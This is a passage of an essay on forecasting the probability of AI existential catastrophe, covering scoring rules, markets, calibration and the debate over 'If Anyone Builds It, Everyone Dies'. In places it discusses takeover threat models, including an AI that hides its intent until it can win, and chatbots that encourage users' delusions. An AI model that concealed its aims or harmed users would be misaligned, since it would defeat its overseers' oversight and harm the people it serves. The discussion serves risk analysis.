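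Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, describes a survival story that doesn't fit the four layers well. Many superhuman AI systems might exist, some or all of them badly aligned and beyond human control, but none can take over because the others would stop it. Dung doesn't think a catch-all layer helps, because nobody can estimate the chance of scenarios they haven't imagined. He recommends using survival stories to find an upper bound on p(doom) and premises like Carlsmith's to find a lower one. If the lower bound is higher than the upper one, at least one of the estimates is wrong. Someone who accepted Carlsmith's original numbers and gave each survival layer a 90% chance of working would fail this test, because they would put doom above 5% by 2070 but at most 0.01% over thousands of years.

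The bounds are only as accurate as the probabilities assigned to each step. If the author of a list of premises overestimates their probabilities, the resulting "lower bound" can be too high, even if the list omits many other routes to catastrophe.

In *AI Survival Stories: Responses to Critics*, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound on the risk, but doubt that it overestimates the risk by much. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing reasons the friend might stay away: illness, a better party, a babysitter who cancels. There might be other reasons, but it would be odd if the friend stayed home for one of them. The comparison is a little generous to their model, because a list of survival stories is more likely to be incomplete when nobody has seen a civilization survive superintelligence. Still, giving all the unlisted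 stories together a 10% chance would lower the 6.25% estimate only to 5.6%, and they would need a 90% chance to lower it by a factor of ten.

### Which choices of structure matter most

The effects of these choices are easiest to compare in odds, starting from four layers that each have a 50% chance of working:

| Structure | p(doom) | Odds of doom |
|---|---|---|
| One working layer is enough | 6.25% | 1 to 15 |
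| Same, with a 10% chance of rescue by something unlisted | 5.6% | 1 to 17 |
| Same, with a 50% chance of rescue by something unlisted | 3.1% | 1 to 31 |
| Same, with four unlisted stories at 50% each | 0.4% | 1 to 255 |
| Oversight depends partly on alignment | 9.4% | 1 to 10 |
| The layers all work or all fail together | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| Every layer has to work | 93.75% | 15 to 1 |

The odds depend most on whether one success is enough or everything has to go right, which changes them by a factor of 225. Assuming complete dependence between the layers changes them by a factor of 15, and allowing generously for four unknown stories changes them by a factor of 17. Splitting a step into smaller ones doesn't change the answer for someone who estimates each one's probability given the earlier ones, but it can change the answer enormously for someone who writes 50% or 80% beside every item.

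Disputes about individual steps often matter less. Raising oversight's chance of success from 50% to 60% lowers p(doom) from 6.25% to 5%. Two people arguing over those 10 percentage points should first discuss whether one working layer would be enough.

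## Can a forecast of human extinction be checked or rewarded?

Nobody can score a p(doom) as they would score a weather forecast, whether people build it from steps or state it in one go. Humanity can go extinct only once, and no one would be left to compare the forecasts with the outcome. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, quote the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that apocalyptic predictions can't be verified by experiment, "at least not more than once". Survival is weak evidence about who was right. If people are still here in 2100, someone who put the risk of extinction at 0.1% will have given survival a probability of 99.9%, and someone who said 10% will have given it 90%, which is only slightly worse.

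Forecasts of ordinary rare events can be checked against many cases. An insurer who thinks that 1 in 1,000 houses burns down each year can count fires, though this takes thousands of houses. Even if the insurer is right, a sample of 1,000 houses will have no fires in 37% of years. A sample of 3,000 will have none in only 5% of years, so a year without fires in that sample would be a good reason to lower the estimate.

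*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) uses a thought experiment to argue that the problem is far worse for general forecasting records. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. The events' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the two forecasters answer different questions. Identifying the better forecaster with 95% confidence would then take about 100 million forecasts using the logarithmic score, and about a trillion using the Brier score. The paper concludes that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating tiny risks.

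That conclusion is too strong for rare events in general. Most of the noise in the example comes from luck on ordinary questions, which cancels out if both forecasters answer the same questions. By a rough calculation with the logarithmic score, about 100,000 shared questions would then be enough, or about 1,000 if all of them were about events with a true probability below 1%. Such a test could use accidents, illnesses and freak weather. It would show who is good at judging those risks, but there are no comparable extinctions to include.

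### Why only survival can pay

Prediction markets normally reward people for being right, but a market on extinction can reward only those who bet on survival. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if humanity is still alive in 2050, and Ben thinks there is a 20% chance that it won't be. By the usual reasoning, the ticket is worth $80 to him. But money is useless to Ben if everyone is dead, and the ticket pays in full in every future where he can spend anything. If the alternative is keeping his savings in cash until 2050, he should buy at any price below $100, and so should someone who puts the risk at 1%. The market price would therefore imply a p(doom) near zero whatever the traders believed.

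Forecasting sites that award points have the same problem. A forecaster with credence q who states p expects a logarithmic score of q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). For an event like an election, this is highest at p = q, so the scoring rule is proper. It is not proper for extinction, because nobody will be left to record the first term. A forecaster who cares about points then maximizes (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0. Someone who believes 20% and says so will score −0.22 if humanity survives, but would have scored −0.001 by saying 0.1%.

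Narayanan and Kapoor suspect a bias in the other direction, toward high forecasts. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for a forecast of 0% if the event happens, so they think an unsure forecaster will sensibly choose the high end of their range. This could affect forecasts of disasters that people survive, but after extinction nobody would be left to apply the penalty. High forecasts aren't necessarily exaggerated, either. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should say about 0.5%, the average of the two.

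### Records on questions that do resolve

Since forecasters can't build a track record on extinction, the obvious substitute is to trust those who have been right about other things. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a direct test of this, because its participants answered 172 questions with different deadlines. By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute knew the outcomes of 38 of them, covering AI progress, energy technology, and nuclear and biological weapons.

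Both groups underestimated AI, and superforecasters did so by more. These are the probabilities they gave to the results that AI systems went on to achieve:

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

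If the four results were independent, the whole set would be about 65 times more likely under the experts' forecasts than under the superforecasters'. They clearly aren't independent, since anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would miss all four. It's safer to count them as one or two surprises.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts also predicted twice as much carbon capture from the air as superforecasters did, and both predictions were at least 30 times too high. So the experts may have done better on AI partly because they expected rapid change in general.

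Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with views about long-run risks, including the risk from AI. The most accurate quarter of participants didn't consistently give higher or lower estimates of those risks than the rest.

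That result weakens the argument for preferring the superforecasters' 0.38% to the AI experts' 3% because superforecasters have better records. Their records were no better in this tournament, at least on the questions that have resolved. But the result doesn't prove that forecasting skill is irrelevant to p(doom). The participants' accuracy varied little, which makes any correlation hard to find, and many of the questions were about rare events or things that change slowly.

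The superforecasters' low p(doom) rested partly on doubt that very capable AI would arrive soon. Their misses on AI give them good reason to reduce that doubt, but they have learned much less about whether such AI would kill everyone. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

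### Smaller disasters and longer horizons

Another substitute is to forecast disasters that leave survivors. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Philip Tetlock in which AI systems forecast harms from AI. The harms range from a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage to the loss of 10% of the world's population. The systems give the largest a probability below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. People will be able to check the forecasts of smaller disasters, and Harford thinks the results might be informative about larger ones.

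How informative small accidents are about extinction depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they get deadlier. Suppose AI accidents that kill at least 1,000 people happen once a decade. If accidents ten times as deadly are ten times rarer, one that kills all 8 billion people would happen about once in 80 million years. If they are only about three times rarer, it would happen about once in 28,000 years. A few decades of small accidents could hardly show which pattern holds all the way to extinction. An AI takeover may also not follow either pattern, because a system that waits until it can win might cause no small accidents first.

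Researchers have disagreed widely even about risks with better data. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the chance that influenza research would cause a pandemic. Both came from the same simple model, which multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would spread, but they differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

Tetlock has also tested whether anyone can forecast politics over periods as long as a typical p(doom) covers. In 2023 he and three colleagues published an analysis of forecasts that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997, looking 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster for borders as the forecasts looked further ahead.

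This is modest support for AI experts, because it shows that knowledge of a subject can be useful decades ahead. But nuclear proliferation is a favorable case because it moves slowly, there were many countries to forecast, and several had already built the bomb. AI catastrophe has no earlier cases for specialists to learn from, so it's unclear whether it is more like proliferation or borders.

### Rewarding people for predicting each other

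If the true answer will never be available, organizers can use *reciprocal scoring*. They divide skilled forecasters into separate groups and reward each person for predicting the median forecast of another group. Karger, Monrad and colleagues argue in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) that if you expect the other group to work hard and get close to the truth, your best strategy is to look for the truth yourself.

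In their example of what could go wrong, three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if all three agree. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Any of these answers is stable once all three give it, because anyone who changes their answer loses the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one forecaster always does the serious work, and that everyone who does it reaches the same answer, then 500 million is the only stable outcome.

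The paper also has a more general model. Each forecaster cares somewhat about being right, with weight α, and about being close to the others' average, with weight π. Their best forecast is

f = (α × own estimate of the truth + π × expected average of the others) / (α + π).

If people's errors are independent and unbiased, each person's best guess at the others' average is also their best guess at the truth. The reward then gives them no reason to distort their answers, and a larger prize makes it worthwhile to gather better information.

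Forecasters who are rewarded for predicting another group's median have a reason to misreport their own beliefs when they expect that median to be wrong. Suppose Clara believes the risk of extinction is 1%, expects the other group's median to be 9%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about reporting the truth. Her best answer is (1% + 3 × 9%) / 4 = 7%. Karger and colleagues reply that people have little reason to expect a biased response from a group with an excellent record. That is convincing for next month's oil price, but forecasters of AI extinction have good reason to think that other skilled people might be badly wrong, since they can see that their estimates differ by factors of a thousand.

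Private information causes a similar problem, because a fact is worth using only if the other group also knows it. The proposed remedy is large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But sharing doesn't help when people hear an insight and reject it.

The method did well in an experiment on questions that could be checked. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast COVID cases, weather, share prices and similar quantities for the end of that month. One group could win prizes for being close to the actual outcome, another for being close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third by lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups were equally accurate and both beat the third. On a second measure, which covered each person's whole range of forecasts, the second group did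 slightly worse than the first. But unlike with extinction, everyone could look up recent figures for these quantities, so searching for the truth was the easiest way to predict the panel.

The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions. Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower risks of extinction themselves, but this is only weak evidence for the lower numbers. These participants may have been careful thinkers who judged both other people and the risk well. They could also have done well just by assuming that others agreed with them, as people often do, because most of the forecasts were low. A participant at 0.5% who made that assumption would have predicted the superforecasters' median much better than one at 20%, without any special insight.

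Narayanan and Kapoor add that future tournaments may be worse, because the 2022 medians are now public. Forecasters who are paid to match each other could start from 0.38% or 3% and adjust a little, so their answers would converge even if nobody had learned anything.

### What interest rates can reveal

A pessimist can benefit from a bet on extinction if the optimist pays first. The optimist hands over $100 now, and the pessimist repays a larger sum in 2036 if humanity is still around. Ignoring ordinary interest, a pessimist who gives extinction by then a 20% chance breaks even by promising $125, because they see only an 80% chance of having to repay it. Since this bet is a loan, the interest rates on ordinary long-term loans might reflect how likely people think extinction is.

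Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, develop this idea. People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either belief reduces the supply of savings and pushes up *real* interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. In the simplest version,

r = ρ + g/σ,

where r is the real interest rate, g is the growth of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to move consumption from one year to another. The term ρ is impatience, which includes the yearly chance of extinction. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 1% a year gives an interest rate of 2%. Growth of 30%, which the three economists use as their benchmark for AI that goes well, gives 31%.

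Actual rates are nowhere near that. In a March 2026 interview, Halperin said the 30-year real rate was 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). In an earlier version of the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low rates that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it.

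The method is much less informative about moderate values of p(doom). The next table assumes that everyone assigns the same probability to extinction within ten years, spread evenly over the decade, and that AI has no effect on growth.

| Extinction within ten years | Yearly risk | Approximate rise in the ten-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.1 points |
| 10% | 1.0% | 1.1 points |
| 50% | 6.7% | 7 points |
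| 95% | 26% | 35 points |

Today's rates show that investors as a whole don't expect near-certain doom within the decade. But if they all agreed with Evan Hubinger's figure of just over 10%, the ten-year rate would rise by only about one percentage point. Halperin notes that rates have risen by 3 or 4 points since the depths of the COVID recession, probably because of monetary policy. Movements of that size could easily hide a one-point effect.

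Some of the assumptions matter more for growth than for extinction. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" isn't a single thing. Chow and colleagues accept that if AI produces a stream of desirable new goods, people may still want to save for them, and rates need not rise, but they point out that the prospect of extinction would raise rates anyway. Halperin also assumes that people don't save for their heirs, which matters less for extinction because there would be no heirs to save for.

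A more serious weakness is that someone has to act on the belief. If ordinary savers never think about extinction, the theory depends on professional investors to price in the risk. An investor who is sure that extinction is coming can sell long-term bonds, but profits only if other people become worried and rates rise before it happens. Bond prices therefore probably reflect what investors expect other investors to believe more than what the best-informed person thinks will happen.

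The most direct evidence doesn't fit the simple theory well. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which leading companies released AI models. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. Under the simple theory, yields should have risen if investors had taken those releases as signs of faster growth or greater danger.

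One explanation is that each release made investors less worried about extinction, or less hopeful of unlimited abundance, which has the same effect in the model. The average release would then have lowered the yearly probability investors gave to either outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. If the 30 reductions were permanent and nothing offset them, they would add up to about 3 points, so investors would have had to start with a yearly probability of at least 3%. It's hard to believe that bond traders thought the probability was that high in 2022. Andrews and Farboodi give other explanations, such as AI profits going to wealthy people who save more, or AI making US government debt safer. They say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

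### Should the numbers guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think these failures are a reason to keep p(doom) out of public policy. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic only with a suitable reference class, a reliable theory or, failing both, a relevant track record. Insurers use a reference class, such as past accidents among similar drivers. Scientists who study asteroids have a theory that relates the size of an impact to its frequency, and thousands of small impacts to test it on. Forecasters of AI extinction have none of these, so Narayanan and Kapoor call their probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers".

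The objection became popular again after Hubinger's post in September 2026. Gold (2026) argued in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that a percentage from a senior researcher implies evidence that doesn't exist. Epidemiologists could study earlier outbreaks during the COVID pandemic, but AI researchers have nothing similar. Even Geoffrey Hinton, who told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable", added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Harford quotes this with approval and doubts that trading p(doom)s is a good way to start a serious conversation. He recalls a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't consider what form the computers would take, so even a perfect forecast would not have prepared the company for laptops.

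The better argument in Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* is that people can check a rain forecaster's hundreds of forecasts together, which they can't do with a p(doom). The essay goes further and says that a p(doom) isn't a claim about the world at all, because no outcome could show that someone's 30% was mistaken, but that is also true of any single 30% forecast of rain.

Scott Alexander had already defended probabilities for one-off events in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. One of his arguments is that percentages are clearer than words. Reaching Pluto by 2050 and reaching the Andromeda galaxy by then are both "very unlikely", but not equally so. He adds that a number doesn't have to indicate how much evidence its author has, since listeners can ask about that separately. The right probability of heads is 50% both for a fair coin and for a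 coin that is biased in an unknown direction.

Alexander is less convincing when he says that someone with no knowledge about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. The answer depends on how that person divides up the possibilities. If they assign equal probabilities, extinction gets 50% when the only other outcome is survival, but a third when the other outcomes are permanent disempowerment and neither. He doesn't rely on the 50% figure, though, because he thinks everyone knows something relevant, such as that most technologies haven't destroyed the world.

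Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with him in principle, but they argue that governments owe the public an explanation when they restrict people's freedom, and that "a forecaster said 10%" isn't one. That's a good reason not to base a ban on a survey median, but it doesn't justify acting as if the probability were zero.

A government can decline to estimate the risk of human extinction from AI, but it still has to act as if that risk were above or below some level. Suppose a safety program costs $80 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, and valuing each life at $1 million, the program is worth its cost if the risk is above 1 in 10,000. A government that accepts those figures and still rejects the program is treating the risk as lower than that. Its decision doesn't reveal an exact p(doom), because it could instead dispute the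 figures or object to the program on other grounds. But nobody could defend the decision without some view about whether the risk is above or below the threshold.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make a forecast without a reference class when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. They also say that a p(doom) of 15% is about a thousand times too high for them to call someone a techno-optimist, which puts their cutoff near 0.015%. One of their readers replied that uncertainty applies in both directions, so if policies should still be beneficial when the risk is negligible, they should also be beneficial when it is high.

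Some decisions don't require a precise probability. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate that even a low probability of catastrophe would justify spending heavily on AI safety. The Cosmos Institute points out that governments pay for pandemic preparedness without agreeing on the chance of the next pandemic, and recommends cheap, reversible measures and thresholds for observable harm. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, notes that policymakers can ask experts for things other than probabilities. These approaches work best for measures that are cheap compared with the possible loss. They are less helpful for deciding on a long halt to AI development, which could be essential or could be a very costly response to a tiny risk.

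For a choice like that, the most useful forecast is how much a policy would change the risk, but it is easy to get wrong. Karger and colleagues warn that forecasters may predict more COVID deaths if the government requires masks, even if they think masks save lives, because governments are more likely to require them in a bad outbreak. The same could happen with a pause in AI development. Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous, with a 40% risk of extinction, or fairly safe, with a 4% risk, and a pause would halve the risk in either case. Suppose also that governments pause 90% of the time in the dangerous world and 10% of the time in the safe one. Then the probability of extinction is 18.2% given a pause and 7.6% given no pause, so the pause looks harmful even though it halves the risk in both worlds. Karger and colleagues avoid this by asking forecasters to assume that the government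 adopts the policy immediately, whatever the circumstances. In this example, forecasters would then give 11% with a pause and 22% without one.

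## What would justify a probability near 0% or 100%?

Nobody can score a p(doom) for accuracy, so an extreme one is only as credible as the reasons for it, whether it is near 0% or near 100%.

Yampolskiy's 99.99% is the highest of the well-known figures. Scribner reports it without a deadline, which makes it easier to defend. A constant risk of 1% a year reaches a cumulative 99.99% in about 920 years, though anyone relying on this would have to explain why the risk never falls.

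In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat extinction as the near-certain result of building artificial superintelligence under two conditions that the title omits. Lawfare quotes their claim that everyone on Earth will die if any company or group builds one "using anything remotely like current techniques" and "based on anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". Soares repeated both conditions in an interview for Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025) and added "anytime soon". A sympathetic *Book Review* on LessWrong accepts the claim with "probably" inserted before "dies".

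Yudkowsky objects to stating a p(doom), partly because his own estimates have been so unstable. Max Harms, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, guesses in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that Yudkowsky would put the probability of existential catastrophe at about 99% if someone builds a strong superintelligence without any breakthrough in alignment. Someone who agreed, but thought there was only a 60% chance of anyone building one without such a breakthrough this century, would put the probability of catastrophe by that route at about 59%. Harms writes that the institute's greatest hope is a global ban that gives alignment research time to catch up.

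Yann LeCun, David Thorstad and some superforecasters put the probability near 0%. LeCun makes only comparisons and gives no number. Thorstad estimates a 0.00002% chance of catastrophe by 2070 through the route Carlsmith describes. The lowest tenth of superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave forecasts as low as about one in 100 billion, excluding forecasts of zero.

### How much evidence an extreme number needs

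One *bit* of evidence doubles the odds. To move from even odds to 99%, a person needs evidence that is 99 times more likely if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't, which is 6.6 bits. The table also shows the bits needed when starting from 5%, the typical answer among machine-learning researchers. The top two rows require evidence for catastrophe, and the others require evidence against it.

| p(doom) | Odds of doom | Bits from even odds | Bits from 5% |
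|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% (Yampolskiy) | 9,999 to 1 | 13.3 | 17.5 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 6.6 | 10.9 |
| 0.38% (median superforecaster) | 1 to 262 | 8.0 | 3.8 |
| 0.00002% (Thorstad) | 1 to 5 million | 22.3 | 18.0 |
| One in 100 billion | 1 to 100 billion | 36.5 | 32.3 |

Yampolskiy's and Thorstad's estimates are almost equally far from 5% in log-odds. They estimated the probabilities of different events, but a machine-learning researcher who finds one estimate absurdly overconfident should be about as suspicious of the other.

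A forecaster can add up the bits of evidence from separate arguments only if each argument would still shift the odds by as much for someone who had already accepted the others. Seven arguments that each double the odds in this way would move a person from even odds to 128 to 1, or 99.2%.

Suppose all seven arguments assume that training gives AI systems goals nobody chose. Suppose also that if humanity will survive, there is a one in ten chance that a mistake about this assumption makes all seven look convincing anyway. Then all seven looking convincing is at most ten times as likely if humanity won't survive as if it will, so they can't justify moving from a probability of 50% to one above about 91%. An eighth argument with the same assumption wouldn't raise that limit.

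Low estimates can go wrong in the same way. Thorstad gave a probability of 0.1% to Carlsmith's premise that AI will be hard to align, and 0.5% to permanent disempowerment if that and the other earlier premises hold. But if alignment did turn out to be hard, anyone who had given it a 0.1% chance should trust their other judgments about AI less. If that raised the 0.5% to 40%, the overall estimate would be 80 times higher, though still only 0.0018%.

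### How often people are right when they feel sure

People who feel almost certain are wrong much more often than they expect. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed this in a classic set of experiments published in 1977. In one, people answered hundreds of general-knowledge questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and gave the probability that they were right. When they said 100%, they were right 70% to 85% of the time, according to Plous's summary in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*.

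To check whether people were just misunderstanding percentages, the psychologists ran another experiment using odds. Participants saw pairs of causes of death, such as leukemia and drowning, and said which was more common in the United States and how sure they were.

| Odds people claimed | Errors those odds imply | Errors they made |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 1% | 27% |
| 1,000 to 1, after a 20-minute lecture on odds | 0.1% | about 17% |
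| 10,000 to 1 up to 1,000,000 to 1 | 0.01% or less | 10% to 15% |

At the most extreme odds, people made at least 1,000 times as many errors as they claimed they would. They seemed to believe the odds they gave. In a later version of the experiment, 13 of 19 people agreed to bet real money on answers they had rated at 50 to 1 or better, and all 13 would have lost money if the experimenters had collected.

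These error rates don't carry over directly to p(doom). The questions had two possible answers, so a person who knew nothing would still be right half the time. Gigerenzer and colleagues worked out when overconfidence appears, disappears or reverses, and it depends partly on whether the questions are typical of what people meet in life. A quiz with many trick questions, such as ones where people confuse absinthe with amethyst, makes sensible rules of thumb look worse than they are. Plous also notes that weather forecasters, professional oddsmakers and expert bridge players show little or no overconfidence, probably because they regularly find out whether they were right.

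None of this does much to justify an extreme p(doom), because human extinction is not a typical question and nobody gets feedback on it. Technical knowledge doesn't guarantee good calibration either. Before the Challenger disaster, NASA's official estimate was one catastrophic failure in 100,000 space shuttle launches. At that rate, the chance of losing a shuttle within 25 missions was 1 in 4,000, but Challenger was lost on the 25th. The program ended with two losses in 135 flights, so the official estimate was too low by a factor of more than 1,000, even though NASA's engineers had far more relevant data than anyone has about superintelligence.

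Yudkowsky's *Infinite Certainty* proposes a test for such numbers. Someone who is 99.99% sure of a claim should be able to make 10,000 independent claims with equal confidence and be wrong about once. Yudkowsky thought a person might manage this with claims like "2 + 2 = 4", but not with claims like "53 is a prime number" if each of the 10,000 had to be a new kind of claim that needed its own method of checking. At 99.9999%, a person would have to make a million claims with about one mistake, which would take about a year at one claim every 20 seconds for 16 hours a day.

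At that pace, Yampolskiy would have to talk for three and a half days while making only one mistake, and Thorstad for nearly five years. Their claims would also have to be about as difficult as predicting what a new technology will do to humanity. It's hard to imagine anyone making even 100 claims like that with only one error, which is the standard for the 99% that Harms attributes to Yudkowsky.

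*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes close to applying this test to Yudkowsky. After reading old papers and mailing lists, the writer concluded that a dramatic, confident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career, and that the older beliefs had turned out wrong while the unresolved ones looked overconfident in hindsight. Nobody can measure calibration precisely from a few beliefs chosen by a critic, but a few errors are enough to cast doubt on 99% confidence. Someone who is right 99% of the time has only a 0.4% chance of being wrong about two or more of ten independent claims.

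Some stated probabilities fail the test by a wide margin. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* discusses a person who gave evolution a probability so small that making one claim every Planck interval (about 10⁻⁴³ seconds) since the Big Bang, without a single mistake, would not justify it. That record would justify a probability no lower than about 1 in 10⁶¹. The chance of a mistake in the person's reasoning was far higher than that, and less extreme estimates have the same weakness.

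### When an extreme number is sound

Extreme probabilities are often right, however. A person with one ticket in a lottery of 100 million should be 99.999999% sure that it will lose. They could say the same of each of millions of other tickets and almost never be wrong. If their ticket did win, checking the numbers a few times would be enough to convince them, despite the initial odds of 100 million to one against it.

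Evidence strong enough to do this is quite ordinary. Xu, in *Strong evidence is common*, gives the example of telling a stranger his name. Suppose, generously, that one person in a million is called Mark Xu. The stranger would probably still bet at 20 to 1 that his driver's license says Mark Xu. Hearing the name has raised the odds by a factor of 20 million, or about 24 bits, which is more than it takes to move from even odds to Thorstad's number.

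The introduction is such strong evidence because almost nobody with a different name would say "Mark Xu". *Weak Evidence is Common* replies that evidence is this strong mainly when sources are honest and the claim is very unlikely to begin with. Evidence on other questions is usually much weaker. For example, asking people whether they are overconfident reveals little about whether they are.

Most evidence about AI is of the weaker kind. Soares told Clearer Thinking that today's chatbots would be mostly helpful whether developers were learning to make them care about the right things or the chatbots had strange drives that happened to produce good behavior in training, so their helpfulness is not evidence either way. He puts more weight on failures, such as chatbots that encourage a user's psychotic delusions even though, when asked, they can say what they should do instead. These failures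 favor his theory, but early systems would probably have serious faults even in worlds where people eventually solve alignment. The failures therefore can't be anywhere near 99 times likelier in worlds headed for doom.

Someone can also be nearly certain of an outcome without knowing how it will come about. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity's chances against a superintelligence to a person's chances in a chess game against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will win, even though nobody can predict the moves. Programmers know how Stockfish searches for good moves and have tested it thoroughly, people have lost many games against it, and it wins whichever opening they choose. A probability very close to 100% can be justified when the mechanism has been tested, there are many comparable cases, and the outcome doesn't depend on the details.

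Forecasts of AI catastrophe have much less of each. The chess comparison is about who would win a conflict, and doesn't show that there will be one. Pessimists who expect a conflict rely on a theory about how training shapes goals, which researchers have tested only on systems much weaker than a superintelligence.

Optimists don't have a tested mechanism either. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the case for power-seeking AI needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, and that none of the leading defenses establishes one. If that's correct, it is a good reason not to be 99% sure of doom, but a much weaker reason to be 99.9% sure that the problem won't arise, because a claim can be true even when the known arguments for it fail.

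Comparable cases are just as scarce. People have predicted the end of humanity many times and have always been wrong, which shows how easy it is to invent a plausible story about extinction. But if one of the predictions had come true, nobody would be alive to count them, so their failure is weak evidence about the risk. Pessimists prefer to cite human evolution, in which natural selection favored people who passed on their genes, yet their descendants invented birth control. This is a single case, and AI developers, unlike evolution, can train for the goals they want and test systems in unfamiliar situations.

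The pessimists' best argument for near-certainty is that the details don't matter. If humanity has to get many difficult things right, as Soares believes, one can predict failure without knowing which of them will go wrong. Katja Grace, who led the large survey of AI researchers, suspects that people reach this conclusion partly through a habit of treating any force above zero as unlimited. For example, they count a pause in AI development as no pause at all if it can't last forever, and they call a regulation worthless if it won't stop every dangerous project. Grace offered this as a weak guess and admitted that it might be unfair. Even so, the size of such effects needs checking, because whether a ten-year delay would be enough depends on how long alignment takes. Optimists can make the reverse mistake, for instance by assuming that an AI system couldn't take over because it would need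 laboratories and people to help it.

### The dispute over the 2025 book

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025 and rejected its near-certainty. He listed five things that could prevent catastrophe, and estimated each on the assumption that the earlier ones had not:

- Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents (10%).
- Roughly today's training methods make them safe enough (70%).
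- Better alignment methods do (70%).
- A near miss leads people to shut dangerous systems down (60%).
- The systems turn out to be unable to kill or disempower everyone (20%).

That leaves a 90% × 30% × 30% × 40% × 80%, or 2.6%, probability of doom, which he called an insane level of risk. His objection to near-certainty doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Even if each safeguard had a 90% chance of failing, the probability of doom would be only 59%. To reach 99%, each safeguard would need about a 99.8% chance of failing.

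Harms replied that he had fallen for the multiple-stage fallacy even though he knew about it. He double-counted some of his reasons for expecting better alignment methods to work, because they rely on methods, such as shaping an AI system's drives through reinforcement learning, that must already have failed by that stage. The near miss also requires more than he allowed for. An AI system has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, act together, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is 33%, well below 60%.

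These are good criticisms, but they don't raise the estimate close to 99%. Using 33% for the near miss raises the total from 2.6% to 4.4%. Halving the chance that better alignment methods work, to 35%, raises it to 9.4%. To reach a much higher estimate, a person has to believe that the safeguards are almost certain to fail, and criticizing the arithmetic can't establish that claim about AI and politics.

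Harms also argued that the reviewer had misunderstood the book. Its thesis is that everyone will die if someone builds superintelligence with modern methods, and it doesn't specify how confident readers should be. In his view, nobody should become extremely confident of a controversial claim after reading a single book. The mathematician Timothy Gowers found the book better than he expected, but it didn't make him extremely confident. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) urges people to take the danger seriously but describes himself as far too uncertain to argue for a particular position. He admits that his earlier doubts were mostly first-layer objections that people who study the subject had answered long ago. A p(doom) near zero based on such objections is as poorly supported as one near 100% based on a single book.

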